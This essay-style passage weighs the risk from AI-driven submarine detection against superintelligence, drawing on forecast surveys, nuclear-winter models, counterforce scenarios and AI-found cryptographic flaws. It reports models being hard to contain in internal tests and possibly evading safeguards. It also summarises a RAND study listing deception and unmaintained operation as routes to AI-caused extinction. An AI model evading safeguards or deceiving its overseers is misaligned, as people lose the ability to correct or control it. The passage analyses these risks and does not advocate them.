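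Axios went further in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), reporting that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. The account is second-hand, and "hard to control" could mean anything from ignoring instructions to deliberately evading a safeguard. But the people closest to the systems are well placed to judge them, and their companies have commercial reasons to prefer a more reassuring story.

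Misalignment is therefore real, but loss of control on Bostrom's scale remains hypothetical because it would require a system that people could not correct after they noticed the problem. In every incident Anthropic described, people could still change the tests, cut off internet access or retrain the model. Geist's remark that the problem "probably does not exist" now looks wrong about the difficulty of controlling AI, whatever one thinks of superintelligence.

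### Today's sceptics

Doubts about superintelligence have persisted despite recent advances in AI. Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied information technology policy for four decades, argues that people who fear an all-powerful AI misunderstand both how AI works and how societies shape technology. According to TUN's *Georgia Tech Scholar*, he concludes that such fears distract from practical problems, for which he favours targeted rules.

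Mueller's point about society is harder to refute with a mathematical proof than Geist's objections were, because it doesn't rely on machines being bad at reasoning. Laws, companies and courts influence what people build and how much power they give it. But the argument depends on institutions recognising a dangerous system in time. A two-month delay is harmless when the problem is a false tip in a spam folder, but it might not be when the system is much more capable.

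The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, disputes the idea that AGI is inevitable. In *The AGI Mythology*, the institute objects that AI companies constantly describe AGI as months or weeks away, and that this promise distorts many debates about how AI affects society. The companies' financial interest in such forecasts is a good reason to discount them, but not to discount a proof that outsiders have checked.

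Other critics have returned to Geist's comparison between imagined and present dangers. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) accuses the technology industry of being too busy with imaginary doomsdays to pay attention to the false intelligence report about a Chinese ship. In the Bulletin article *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that existing AI could cause a nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. Their argument is stronger than Geist's because it holds even if superintelligence is likely, but it gives no grounds for ignoring superintelligence.

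### Has Geist changed his mind?

Geist does not appear to have withdrawn his 2015 argument, and he still studies the limits of machines. The full title of his 2025 RAND report calls it a framework for identifying "fundamental limits" on AGI.

But he no longer treats very powerful AI as safe for policymakers to ignore. With four colleagues, he wrote *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) for people preparing for transformative AI. It argues that humanity can gain the benefits of AI only if people keep meaningful control over their own future and rival powers remain stable enough to make that possible. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese version under the same title, highlights its claim that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding futures in which they can no longer govern themselves.

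RAND's wider research programme on the subject has been more explicit. *On the Geopolitics of AGI* calls AI that exceeds human abilities "a technically credible possibility" and warns that assuming otherwise would leave the United States unprepared if it arrived. Geist did not sign that statement as his own view, so it doesn't show whether he still considers superintelligence "a practical impossibility". Someone who does could still want governments to prepare for AI well short of superintelligence. Even if that is his position, the 2026 paper is hard to reconcile with his earlier advice that AI safety research was a poor use of money.

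## How soon, how likely and how deadly is each?

Geist's advice depended heavily on timing, and expert opinion in 2015 supported it. In a poll reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median estimate was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050. The experts expected superintelligence within another 30 years. DARPA had already tested its submarine-hunting prototypes at sea. By late 2026, however, some forecasters expected superintelligence well before the oceans became "transparent", meaning that submarines could no longer hide in them.

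### When might superintelligence arrive?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He reasons that AI will soon do AI research as well as the best people, which will squeeze many years of progress into one.

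Part of his evidence comes from METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up, though the two companies may differ or be measuring different things.

Patel argues mainly by analogy with mathematics, where AI is very good at solving problems that somebody else has posed but has hardly begun to supply the new concepts and understanding that mathematicians also want. An AI company mostly wants training methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why, so the same narrow skill could be more useful there. The analogy is weaker because testing a training method can take far longer than checking a proof. Epoch AI's models also failed to invent a good training method when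 they tried. One reader, who uses AI every day at work, told Patel that nothing like this was happening there. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agreed that the models' poor ability to learn limits their productivity.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In an earlier interview with Patel, he and a colleague argued that artificial general intelligence was about three decades away. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's current median date for full automation as 2040. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 10–20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, puts it above 50%.

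They disagree mainly about whether AI can greatly improve itself without more computer chips. If AI can keep improving its own software on the same machines, ten years of progress might fit into six months. If researchers soon run out of improvements they can test on their existing chips, further progress will have to wait for new data centres. Nobody has tested this, and Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for high confidence.

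The most alarming forecast is the judgement of one person, Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

Surveys of larger groups have given later dates. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate was a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A year earlier, the median date had been 2060 (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026).

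The wording of the question affected the forecasts even more than the year it was asked. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the median date was more than 69 years later. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two questions should have similar answers. Many of the researchers evidently had no settled forecast.

Researchers have also predicted that some advances would come later than they did. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the next survey in the series, from 2024. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the survey's median respondent expected AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. AI solved one of those problems, about the equations that describe how fluids flow, in September 2026.

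A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up to follow AI over several years did only slightly better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. Most of the panel's forecasts were far more conservative than what AI company leaders were saying about superintelligence.

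In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) and the public when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median answers, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, were 2030 for the experts, 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public. All three groups expected AI to manage tasks of only three to four hours by the end of 2026. Todd says AI had already reached three hours in April.

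Todd compared many forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. Experts also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to move the survey dates earlier, but it doesn't show by how much, because Todd mostly scored forecasts of test results and company revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or the size of the economy by now. Forecasters who underestimated progress in mathematics could still overestimate it in robotics or medicine.

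### Do "near-term" and "long-term" still fit?

The table sets these dates beside the forecasts for the oceans.

| Event | Forecaster | Forecast made | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best experts in every field | Patel | 2026 | By 2030 |
| Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo | 2026 | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Intelligence explosion | Erdil | 2026 | 10–20% before 2029 |
| Full automation | Erdil | 2026 | 2040 (median) |
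| Machines better at every task | Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2047 (median) |
| Transparent oceans | Stupples | 2025 | 2030s |
| Transparent oceans | Bradbury and colleagues | 2020 | 80% by the 2050s |
| Missile submarines still hidden | Stefanick | 2025 | Until at least 2045 |

By most of these forecasts, superintelligence is now at least as close as transparent oceans. Even Erdil, one of the sceptics, expects full automation while submarines are, by Stefanick's estimate, still hidden. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told military readers of the news site Defense One that superintelligence might arrive the following year.

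The events in the table are not equally dangerous, however. Superintelligence would not be a disaster if people could control it, and neither would the ability to find submarines if navies chose not to attack them. A government might also fear for its submarines in 2030 even if they would remain safe until 2060. And AI has already contributed to a false intelligence report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. So "near-term" still fits Geist's broader claim about military AI, but it no longer distinguishes his example of submarine-hunting drones from superintelligence.

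The time left to prepare also differs. The US Navy intends its new Columbia-class missile submarines to serve into the 2080s, so it has to think now about sensors that may not exist for decades, but it could add decoys or change its patrols in the meantime. If Patel is right, anyone who wants to make superintelligence safe has about four years.

### How likely is nuclear war?

Few studies have asked the same people about both dangers. The best known is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) describe in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and the rest were mostly specialists in particular risks. They spent months exchanging arguments and revising their answers.

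A catastrophe here means the danger kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left. The table gives the median estimate of the chance of each by 2100. The specialists answered about their own subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction through nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |
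| Extinction through AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups disagreed about which danger was more likely to cause a catastrophe, but both thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Their AI estimates now look less reliable, because they expected the technology to develop much more slowly than it has. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the AI specialists 8.6%, that AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, which it did that July. This doesn't prove that they were wrong about extinction, which depends on much more than mathematical ability.

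For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the institute asked a new group of 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045, a century after Hiroshima. The median answer was about 5% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. Spread evenly over the 21 years, these are yearly risks of about 0.24% and 0.05%.

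It is hard to know which forecasts of nuclear war to trust, because there have been too few nuclear wars to check them against. In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar surveyed about 80 specialists on weapons proliferation, who on average put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at 29%. No attack came, but there was a 71% chance of that even if their estimate was right, so the outcome is only weak evidence about their accuracy.

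The historical record only loosely limits estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the risk had been 3.6% every year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would have been about 5%, so a steady risk much higher than 3.6% looks unlikely. But the record is compatible with yearly risks as different as 1% and 0.05%.

Small yearly risks add up. If p is the yearly risk and n the number of years, then

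chance of at least one nuclear war = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1% a year, the chance is 9.6% over ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 19% over the 21 years to 2045, nearly four times the nuclear experts' median. Anyone who describes the danger as "1%" therefore has to say over what period.

### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

Grace and colleagues asked researchers several versions of a question about extinction. In one, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces, they asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it just as permanently and severely. The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median estimate of 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because some gave very high figures.

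The 5% for AI matches the nuclear experts' median, but the two numbers measure different things. The AI question has no deadline, so nobody can turn the answer into a yearly risk. It also counts outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control. The nuclear question covers only the period up to 2045 and requires only 10 million deaths, about one person in 800.

Only 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey responded, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The organisation says it worked hard to avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions, and that a rival survey had a response rate of 4%. Self-selection can make a large difference. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard on AI risk asked their audience a similar question, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%.

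Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the 2023 survey and reports the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. That complaint is about where attention should go, so it doesn't show that 5% is too high. A better reason to doubt the figure is that AI researchers have no special training in forecasting or in how societies respond to a dangerous technology.

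More recent estimates are higher but not necessarily better. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reports that respondents to a new study saw a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe within five years, such as one that caused a million deaths. That would be about 4.4% a year, about 18 times the nuclear experts' estimate for a much deadlier event. But the headline gives one in five as the share of scientists who believe AI could develop dangerous capabilities, not the chance of a catastrophe, so the 20% figure needs caution.

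Readers have made a similar mistake with the Forecasting Research Institute's AI panel. The institute first presented one result as a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected this after a reader objected. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would say, in 2030, that events had most resembled the rapid scenario. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still give that answer if they expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

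Some people who work on AI safety give much higher estimates than the survey medians. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high" (interview remarks in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). In September 2026, Christiano warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). By November, according to Mowshowitz's summary, he put the chance of disaster at 50% if companies pressed ahead as fast as they could.

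These people know the newest systems better than most survey respondents. They also chose to work on the problem partly because they thought it was serious, so their views are not a random sample of informed opinion. Christiano's 50% estimate depends on companies not slowing down, and he is trying to persuade them to slow down.

### How much of the nuclear risk comes from submarine hunting?

The estimates of nuclear war cover every cause, including a war over Ukraine or Kashmir in which nobody looks for a missile submarine. The drone danger is only the risk that submarine hunting adds:

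added risk = (chance that submarines become findable, or that a government believes they have) × (chance that this turns a crisis nuclear)

The second factor must leave out crises that would have turned nuclear anyway. No one has surveyed experts on either number, so the ones below are invented for illustration and cover a 20-year period.

| Case | Submarines findable, or believed to be | This turns a crisis nuclear | Added risk |
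|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Middle | 20% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| High | 50% | 10% | 5% |

The 1.5% in the middle case could come from a 30% chance of a serious crisis between the countries concerned and a 5% chance that fear for the submarines turns that crisis into nuclear war. The final result for the middle case, 0.3%, is about a seventeenth of the nuclear experts' 5%.

The low and high cases differ by a factor of 500, although none of the individual numbers is absurd. The high case is hard to reconcile with the experts' estimate. If submarine hunting alone contributed 5%, it would leave almost nothing for the other ways a nuclear war could start, unless most of the wars it caused killed fewer than 10 million people.

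By the same method, the risk from superintelligence is Erdil's figure multiplied by c, the chance that people then lose control with catastrophic results. If his upper figure of 20% is right, this risk equals the middle case for drones when c is 1.5%. If his lower figure of 10% is right, they are equal when c is 3%. So even someone who shares his doubts about an early intelligence explosion would have to be very confident that superintelligence would be safe to think the drones more likely to cause a catastrophe. The comparison also overstates the relative risk from drones, because it counts 20 years for them and only the years until 2029 for superintelligence.

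Using the 20% figure again, c would have to reach 25% in the high case for drones before superintelligence was as likely as drones to cause a catastrophe. A person could reasonably believe that drones are the more likely cause, but that view requires high estimates for submarine detection that the physical evidence does not support.

### How many people would a nuclear war kill?

A nuclear explosion kills people through blast, heat, fire and radiation. A war could also kill people far from any explosion if smoke from burning cities damaged harvests:

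1. Explosions start fires that merge into large firestorms.
2. The fires lift soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out.
3. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years.
4. The surface cools, crops fail and people starve.

Xia, Robock and colleagues modelled these steps in a 2022 paper in the journal Nature Food. The table gives three of their scenarios. A kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons.

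| Weapons used | Soot | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first two rows represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the last represents a war between the United States and Russia. In every row, famine threatens many more people than the explosions kill, about 15 times as many in the last. Most of the people threatened by famine would live in countries that took no part in the war.

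The famine figures assume that international food trade stops, and they would be lower if countries shared food or found new sources of it. The largest scenario also uses more weapons than the roughly 3,570 warheads the United States and Russia have deployed, though fewer than their total stockpiles.

The dispute over nuclear winter is mainly about the first two steps. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a regional nuclear war. They found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and that a serious effect on the world's climate was unlikely. Robock and two colleagues objected that the simulation was based on a suburb with too little to burn. A dense city contains much more fuel, which could make the fire hotter and carry the soot higher.

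A group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found in 2020 that the outcome depended strongly on the amount of fuel. So both sides could be right about different targets. An attack on missile silos in open country might produce little soot, while an attack on large cities might produce a great deal. Nobody can test this on a real city, and there are few good measurements of how high the soot rose in the firestorms of the Second World War. Estimates of direct deaths are therefore more reliable than estimates of famine deaths, but they too depend on which targets the attackers choose and whether people have time to shelter.

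A war that began with submarine hunting could kill far fewer people than any scenario in the table. A nuclear weapon fired at ships or submarines far from land would kill their crews but start no firestorm. The toll would depend on whether the fighting stopped there. At the other extreme, a government that feared losing all its missiles might fire most of them at once.

### Catastrophe and extinction

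Even 5.3 billion deaths would leave well over a billion people alive. In the model, some countries, such as Australia, could still grow enough food for their populations. The survivors might face lasting poverty and further wars, so a nuclear war could end civilisation as people know it without causing human extinction. How much that difference should matter is a moral question.

Superintelligence has no equivalent of the soot models, because nobody can calculate a death toll from a machine that doesn't exist and whose goals are unknown. The worst case is extinction, but humans could lose control of AI without everyone dying. Kokotajlo thinks that misaligned AI will probably be in charge within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially, but he doesn't think everyone will probably be dead by then.

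RAND researchers examined specific ways AI might cause human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025). They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for counterexamples involving nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate.

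The researchers judged nuclear war the least likely of these to kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too spread out for existing weapons to reach them all. They also judged that even bombing the places with the most to burn would put less material into the air than the asteroid impact associated with the end of the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. If AI caused a nuclear war, through drones or otherwise, the result would be horrific but would probably leave survivors.

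They could not rule out the other two, disease and extreme warming. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000, so an AI would also need to find the remaining communities or stop them from recovering. If it controlled enough industry, it could instead produce very powerful greenhouse gases until the planet was too hot to live on.

The researchers concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction in any of these ways: the goal of killing everyone, control of important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping or not noticing, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. Getting all four would probably take time, which would give people a chance to intervene.

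The study does not estimate a probability. It covers only three methods, and a superintelligence might find one it does not cover. This objection is fair but impossible to test, since it would apply to any list of methods, however long. The requirement that the AI have the goal of killing everyone is also open to challenge, since Bostrom's paperclip machine would kill everyone without having that goal.

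## Are the two dangers separate?

Submarine-hunting drones and superintelligence may be linked dangers, though Geist treated them as competing for policymakers' attention. Advanced AI might invent sensors that expose submarines, and a country that feared a rival's AI might start a war to stop it.

### Could AI speed up the hunt?

In *AI and International Security*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. The next ten years of research would then bring a century's worth of progress, so sensors in 2040 would be as good as those otherwise expected around 2130. The US Navy's 12 Columbia-class missile submarines would face sensors about 50 years ahead of those expected when they retire in the 2080s, and this would happen before the last boat had gone on its first patrol.

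Pruet and colleagues offer the factor of ten as a thought experiment, not a forecast, and they say there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science. They quote Kapoor and Narayanan, who warn that AI might even slow science down by helping researchers make good predictions from wrong theories. They also quote Microsoft's chief executive, who hopes to fit 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. A century of progress might also improve methods of hiding submarines as much as methods of finding them.

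Their most concrete example is a better magnetic detector. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, make extremely sensitive detectors but have to be kept very cold. A superconductor that worked at higher temperatures would be easier to use at sea. AI is starting to help researchers look for such materials, though Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough. Natural magnetic noise and a signal that fades quickly with distance would limit even a perfect detector. The main benefit might be that a navy could put good detectors on thousands of small drones.

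### Could superintelligence disarm a nuclear power?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went much further in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thinks a country with superintelligence could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them. Better sensors and analysis would find truck-mounted missiles and even today's quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would cross the border and sabotage weapons. Robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He expects a lead of a couple of years to bring complete dominance.

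Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. An American-led coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A country could do just as well against most of a nuclear power's forces and still lose several cities to the remaining forces. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical "frictions" would slow things down, and his critics' case rests largely on those frictions.

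In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale makes a more detailed case that doesn't need superintelligence. In his scenario, set in the mid-2030s, AI does most programming and routine office work, and one country uses its lead in AI to make military research and production much cheaper. It attacks without warning in peacetime, when the enemy's bombers and mobile missiles are at their bases and only a few submarines are at sea. Its missiles arrive in under ten minutes, but the enemy's leaders need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. A huge missile defence then intercepts any surviving missiles the enemy launches. Pimpale thinks a country could manage this two to five years after gaining a large enough lead.

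### What would have to work at once

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. They described what an attacker would have to do in a March 2026 interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours.

It would have to find every submarine at sea at the same moment, despite decoys and jamming. They rely partly on Stefanick here, so their view adds little evidence beyond Stefanick's.

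They think AI has better prospects of finding mobile missiles. The United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can study, and China parades its launchers in public, which gives developers pictures for training software. But the missiles' owner can respond cheaply, and without advanced AI, by hanging nets over roads, building decoy trucks or moving under cloud.

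An attacker could also try to block the order to retaliate. The American command system has more than 150 parts, and some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. Hacking therefore looks more promising than bombing. But an attacker can't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and the victim might think the intrusion was the start of a nuclear attack. Even if the hack worked, it might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to fire if an attack has destroyed the country.

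Missile defence has to tell real warheads from decoys and hit them within about 30 minutes of launch. Decoys usually cost less than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect defence against missiles would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a port.

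A first strike doesn't have to destroy every warhead if missile defence can stop the rest. Suppose the enemy has 600 warheads, roughly as many as China. The table shows the chance that none gets through, if the defence has the same independent chance of stopping each one.

| Destroyed in the first strike | Warheads left | If the defence stops 90% | If the defence stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 0.2% | 55% |
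| 98% | 12 | 28% | 89% |
| 99.5% | 3 | 73% | 97% |

The United States is a long way from either of these defences. Pimpale says it has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If one Chinese submarine survived and fired about 12 warheads, the 44 interceptors would have a 49% chance of stopping them all. With 120 interceptors, the chance would be above 99%, which is why cheap production matters so much to Pimpale's argument. But if the submarine also released ten convincing decoys for each warhead, the same protection would take 1,320 interceptors.

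A government also couldn't be sure which row of the table described its situation. It can test sensors on its own submarines and interceptors on dummy warheads, but it can't rehearse destroying another country's whole arsenal. Suppose an AI system calculates a 97% chance of success, but the president thinks there is a one in five chance that the enemy has fooled the system, in which case the attack would fail. The overall chance of success is then about 78% (0.8 × 0.97). Lalwani doubts that a president would accept such a system's answer without question.

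Some strategists would accept a disarming strike that only partly succeeded, because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Winter-Levy notes that American policy has long aimed to limit damage in this way. On that view, AI could change what leaders are willing to risk well before it made such a strike reliable.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani still expect a more dangerous nuclear world. Countries that fear AI may build more warheads, drive their missile trucks faster, or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. All three could protect a country's ability to retaliate, but the last two would also make accidents more likely.

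In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) also doubt Aschenbrenner's claim and describe an even more desperate response. A weak country could hide a stockpile of nuclear weapons on its own territory and threaten to set it off, hoping that fear of nuclear winter would deter everyone. Missile defence would be useless against this. The threat may be weaker than they suppose, since explosions far from any city might produce little soot.

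### Which obstacles could more intelligence remove?

A more intelligent machine would help most where the difficulty is knowing what to build or how to interpret data, and less where somebody has to make things, move them or defeat an opponent.

| Obstacle | What more intelligence could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sensors | Find new materials and designs | Building and testing them at sea |
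| Too much data | Notice patterns that people miss | Getting recordings of quiet submarines |
| Ocean noise | Predict some of it and filter it out | Signals too faint to recover |
| Too few drones | Design cheaper drones and better factories | Building the factories and the drones |
| Deployment | Plan where each drone should go | Getting them there and keeping them working |
| Countermeasures | Anticipate some of them | An opponent who also has AI |

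The data in a sonar recording limits how well any machine can decide whether it contains a submarine. If today's software is 6 decibels short of that limit, perfect software would double the detection range, assuming sound spreads evenly in all directions. If it is 1 decibel short, the range would grow by 12%. Winter-Levy mentions Geist's argument that some of these problems may be too hard to compute even for extremely advanced AI, but isn't sure he would go that far.

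A detection network also has to be manufactured and deployed, however fast the research goes. Suppose research would take ten years, manufacturing four and deployment two. Research ten times as fast would cut the total from 16 years to seven, and instant research would cut it only to six.

AI could speed up manufacturing too, but probably not overnight. Stefanick estimated that trailing submarines across American patrol areas would take 100,000 drones. A factory that made 1,000 a year would need a century to build them, or about seven years if its production doubled every year. Robot factories that built more robot factories might be quicker, as Aschenbrenner expects, but they would still need materials, energy and somewhere to put the drones.

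A rival would probably notice such a build-up and respond. Winter-Levy is more worried about software that suddenly gets much more out of data a country already collects, because its rivals might not notice the change. If AI creates new threats faster than countries can adapt to them, one side may at times have a better chance than usual of attacking successfully.

AI could also help the side that is hiding. The Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy suggests that drones could adjust their signals to imitate a missile submarine. Pimpale expects the country with better AI to defeat such tricks faster than its opponent can invent them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on nuclear deterrence and AI, takes a middle position, arguing that retaliatory forces mainly buy time. China could probably use that time to strengthen its forces, because it has its own AI industry,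 but Russia and the smaller nuclear powers would eventually fall too far behind.

So the threat to submarines may come largely from advanced AI. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 30% chance of greatly speeding up science over the next 20 years, and that submarines have a 40% chance of becoming findable if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance that submarines become findable is then 19% (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1), and nearly two-thirds of it comes from the cases where AI speeds up science. Someone who ruled out that speedup but kept the other estimates would have to lower the overall chance to 10%.

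### When AI found flaws in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. But both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that they will not publish their methods.

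An earlier sign came in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers using an AI model found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature system designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither finding affected any system in use.

The December findings show that a trusted defence can have a flaw its users do not notice. If a navy's AI found a similar flaw in how submarines hide, the countries that own those submarines might go on relying on them for months or years. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which also suggests that one country might not stay ahead for long.

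Navies also use cryptography to protect their orders to submarines. Pruet and colleagues had warned in February that an unexpected breakthrough in code-breaking could let an enemy forge messages and cause a dangerous misunderstanding. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether the weaknesses affect military systems.

The analogy is limited because a computer can run a cryptographic attack by itself, while finding submarines takes sensors at sea or overhead and destroying them takes weapons within range.

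It is also much easier to check that a cryptographic attack works than that a disarming strike would, because other people can't try out a strike for themselves. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the inventor of a complete attack can send the code to others, who can see whether it recovers secret keys.

A submarine may not have a comparable flaw to find, either. Much of today's cryptography relies on mathematical problems that people believe are hard but haven't proved to be, so a shortcut may exist. Submarines rely partly on the physics of sound and magnetism to stay hidden, and scientists have measured that physics in great detail. A new idea might get around the limits it puts on detection, but there is less reason to expect one.

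In another way, submarines are worse off. Internet companies can switch to standards that already exist. A navy could change its patrols or add decoys, but replacing a fleet of submarines would take decades.

### Attacking to stop a rival's AI

A country might also start a war because it feared what a rival's AI would become, even before that AI had exposed any submarines. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that no major power would stand by while another built superintelligence.

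They reason that if the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else, perhaps by making the oceans transparent or by stopping retaliatory missiles. Other countries would have a reason to stop the project in either case, and they could go about it in increasingly drastic ways:

1. Spy on the developers.
2. Secretly damage the AI's training.
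3. Openly hack the data centre or its power supply.
4. Bomb the data centre.
5. Attack or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to stop countries from racing for dominance, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attacks. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. They think bombing would probably be unnecessary, and they recommend inspections and building data centres far from cities.

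Pruet and colleagues show why the pace of AI progress matters here. They consider two countries, one of them permanently behind in AI, which can attack its rival's AI or wait. With invented numbers, suppose that it loses 30 if it attacks. If it waits, it loses 10 if AI improves gradually and 80 if a sudden advance gives its rival a decisive advantage. If x is the chance of a sudden advance, then

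expected loss from waiting = 10(1 − x) + 80x = 10 + 70x

Attacking looks better once x is above about 29%. A government that wrongly expected an intelligence explosion might therefore start a real war.

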